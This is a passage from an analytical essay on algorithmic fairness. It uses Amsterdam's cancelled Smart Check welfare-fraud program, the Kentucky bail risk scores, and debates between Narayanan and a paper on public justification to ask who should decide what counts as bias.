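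The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the program was disproportionate.

The developers trained the program on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

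To check for bias, the city had to choose a measure. The table shows four possibilities for the first version of the program.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The program was about 30% harder on non-Dutch applicants by that measure, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last one. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others deserved investigation, so the usual conflict between measures applied. Because these base rates differ, satisfying the city's measure would not have equalized the risk for people with sound applications. If the program had wrongly flagged 13.7%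 of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have faced a 34% risk of investigation, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

The city next ran the program on eleven months of applications, without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers for bias, which organizations rarely do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

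The data scientists responded with a form of reweighing. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among past cases that deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between the nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and men were no better off. The program also became more unequal in its treatment of parents, which the city had not checked.

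Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the program might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. Multicalibration can address part of this problem. But de Zwart also doubted that a city should use past data to judge what its citizens will do.

In 2023 the city tried the program on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the opposite of the first version's errors. The two accounts disagree about whether caseworkers checked the same applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the program had replaced the caseworkers, so the city could not compare their results directly with the program's.

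The project's manager wanted another year of testing. But the city could not rule out that the program discriminated, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped it. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The caseworkers took over again, although the city had found them biased and had not corrected the bias.

### Three explanations of the failure

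A defender of the technical thesis can point to ordinary faults. The threshold for a flag was too low because a much larger share of the training cases than of real cases deserved investigation. The city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but chance may have contributed. Suppose the trial included 800 men and 800 women, and the program wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true rates might be equal. More testing could have shown whether they were. The project had also revealed the caseworkers' bias, which the city might otherwise never have measured.

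The city would not have learned from more testing which measure to use, or why it should correct the program's bias by nationality but not by gender or parenthood. This supports the normative thesis. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, said that questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics or ethics and are "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

The institutional thesis draws attention to who made these decisions. The city told its elected council about the trial only in the month it was due to begin, and did not ask for a vote. Advocates for welfare recipients thought other problems mattered more, including benefits that lagged behind prices, constant paperwork and the city's distrust of applicants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Even a perfectly fair Smart Check would not have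 addressed these problems.

The technical faults explain much of why the trial failed. But a successful trial would not have shown that the city should use the program, because the Participation Council's objection applied to an accurate program too.

### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives the institutional thesis its most general form. He helped write the fairness textbook discussed earlier, and calls that work an "exercise in disillusionment". His argument runs roughly as follows:

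1. Whether a decision is fair to people depends on the whole system that produces it, including the organization, its staff and its procedures for appeal.
2. A program's statistics have only a loose connection with what this system does to people.
3. So it is a mistake to call a program fair or unfair on the basis of its statistics.

A study by Stevenson supports the second premise. It found that when Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, releases rose about equally for both races, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges elsewhere. In an invented example, rural judges release 20 percentage points more defendants of each race, and urban judges release 5 points more. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants are in the rural county, the release rate rises by 17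 points for white defendants and 8 points for Black defendants.

Albright (2019), who also studied Kentucky, found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that judges were more likely to override a recommendation against money bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. Testing the scores alone would reveal neither problem. But not every override is a sign of prejudice. Narayanan cites evidence that judges often depart from scores for moral reasons, such as a belief that young defendants are less culpable.

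Narayanan adds that looking for disparities can hide other harms. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance. One program gave the same video of an applicant a much higher score when someone digitally added a bookshelf. A program that scored people at random would treat every group equally on average but would still demean applicants by making them perform for a machine.

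Green and Hu made a related point in *The Myth in the Methodology* (2018). They warned against mistaking a statistical definition of fairness for fairness itself, a moral idea that people dispute.

Narayanan's conclusion is too strong if taken literally. The safety of a journey depends on the driver, the road and the car, but a brake can still be defective. A hiring program that lowers the scores of applicants from women's colleges likewise has a fault that engineers can find and remove. Narayanan accepts that unequal error rates can be a warning sign, and he credits public pressure with some real repairs, such as Amazon scrapping a résumé-screening program after people found that it was biased against women. A more defensible conclusion is that meeting a statistical requirement is never enough by itself to make a system fair.

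The institutional view also relies on moral philosophy. One of Narayanan's examples is the objection that detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed fails to respect them as responsible agents. This philosophical objection applies even if a risk tool has equal error rates. Anyone who calls an institution broken also needs a view of what it should do. The institutional view therefore still needs philosophical analysis, but it changes the questions. Philosophers would first ask whether a court may jail people because of a prediction, and only then which error rates should be equal.

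Social science can help with such questions. Narayanan describes a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending some time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. In the threshold formula, a false positive therefore does much more harm than courts have assumed.

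Narayanan also doubts that people can settle their values before handing them to engineers. He cites Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover how they weigh competing values only by choosing between particular policies. For instance, Amsterdam's officials might not have known how many needless investigations they would accept to find one more faulty application until they saw what two programs would do. Philosophers work in a similar way when they test a principle against cases.

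### Who may decide?

Even with a good account of the institution, people will disagree about values. Narayanan's example is Amazon's 2016 decision about where to offer free same-day delivery. The company said it considered only cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the chosen areas. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but thinks democratic politics, including public debate outside elections, should decide how much a company must do about past injustice. Scholars can try to change public opinion, but they have no authority to settle the matter.

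*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a paper in Oxford University's research archive, would restrict governments as well as scholars. It argues as follows:

1. In laws, official guidelines and activism, calling an algorithm biased is a moral demand that someone change it, stop using it or compensate people.
2. When people use power or pressure to make a moral demand, it is permissible only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it.
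3. The main accounts of algorithmic bias assume that inequality is unjust in itself, and that anything which contributes to an injustice is wrong.
4. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.
5. So it is wrong to impose these accounts of bias on others.

The second premise rests on respect for people as moral equals. Pressing a demand on someone who rejects it because of a mistake or missing evidence only reminds them of reasons they already have. But if they would still reject it after reasoning perfectly from equally good evidence and with decent motives, pressing it just subjects them to another person's will.

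The paper's main example is a program that detects a serious eye disease. Human graders find 90% of cases in every ethnic group. The program finds 97% of cases in group M and 100% in everyone else, so all groups benefit but a new inequality appears. Egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, see at least one thing wrong with this. People who think that justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone may see nothing wrong. The paper concludes that nobody should impose the label "biased" on this program. But if the program found only 89% of cases in group M, doctors who used it for everyone would give some patients less than the normal standard of care, which is wrong under every reasonable theory.

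A second version of the example tests the assumption about contributing to injustice. Members of group M attend fewer screenings because discrimination has pushed them into insecure work, and they make up only 7.3% of the patients graders refer to specialists. The program refers more of them than before, but their share falls to 7.1% because referrals of other patients rise proportionally more. The paper argues that one can reasonably deny the doctors do anything wrong, since a diagnostic tool can hardly be expected to correct employment discrimination.

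The paper counts an algorithm as biased against a group only if three conditions hold: it is less accurate for that group, its use is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the injustice by neglecting their responsibilities. The Toronto school boards' alphabetical rule would not count as biased because it fails the first condition, as it makes no predictions that could be inaccurate. This suggests that the definition is too narrow, whatever one thinks about equality.

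Egalitarians can object that leaving an algorithm in place is also an exercise of power. Amsterdam's applicants could not refuse the program's check, and some of them could reasonably have rejected it. If every use of power needs a justification that nobody could reasonably reject, the city needed one as much as its critics did. The paper accepts that some vaccine mandates meet its standard, so it does not always favour inaction. But when reasonable people disagree, it defaults to the least demanding theory, which usually benefits whoever already runs the system.

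They can also argue that the second premise undermines itself, because people seem able to disagree reasonably about whether moral demands need this kind of justification. Or they can question which views the paper counts as unreasonable. It counts libertarians who see nothing wrong with private racial discrimination as unreasonable, partly because they cannot explain away the harm and disrespect involved. An egalitarian might say the same about people indifferent to inherited disadvantage.

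The paper's requirement exempts scholarly debate and allows a chief executive to decide that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use. So it would not stop a lender from choosing the less unequal of two models, but it might stop a legislature from requiring that choice on egalitarian grounds. This conflicts with Narayanan's view, which would allow a persuaded public to adopt such a rule despite reasonable opposition. The same objection would apply to many ordinary tax and welfare laws, which is a reason to doubt that the requirement is as strict as the paper claims.

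If the requirement is weaker, someone still has to choose among the values in dispute. Experts can calculate each option's effects, but this does not entitle them to choose for everyone. Narayanan thinks algorithms for allocating donated organs have shifted medical ethics towards maximizing total benefit, with little public awareness. The people affected know about burdens that experts overlook, and Amsterdam's Participation Council improved the program by getting the city to remove features. But such a group does not represent everyone with a stake in the outcome, including taxpayers, and the city was free to ignore the council's main objection.

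An elected legislature has the best claim to decide whether a government should profile its citizens at all, and which inequalities the government must correct. But it can neglect an unpopular minority, and it cannot examine every threshold. In Amsterdam, the council could have voted on these questions in 2019, after hearing from welfare recipients. It could then have asked the data scientists for two or three working versions before choosing a measure of fairness. Instead, officials chose the measure, and council members had their first chance to object after years of work.
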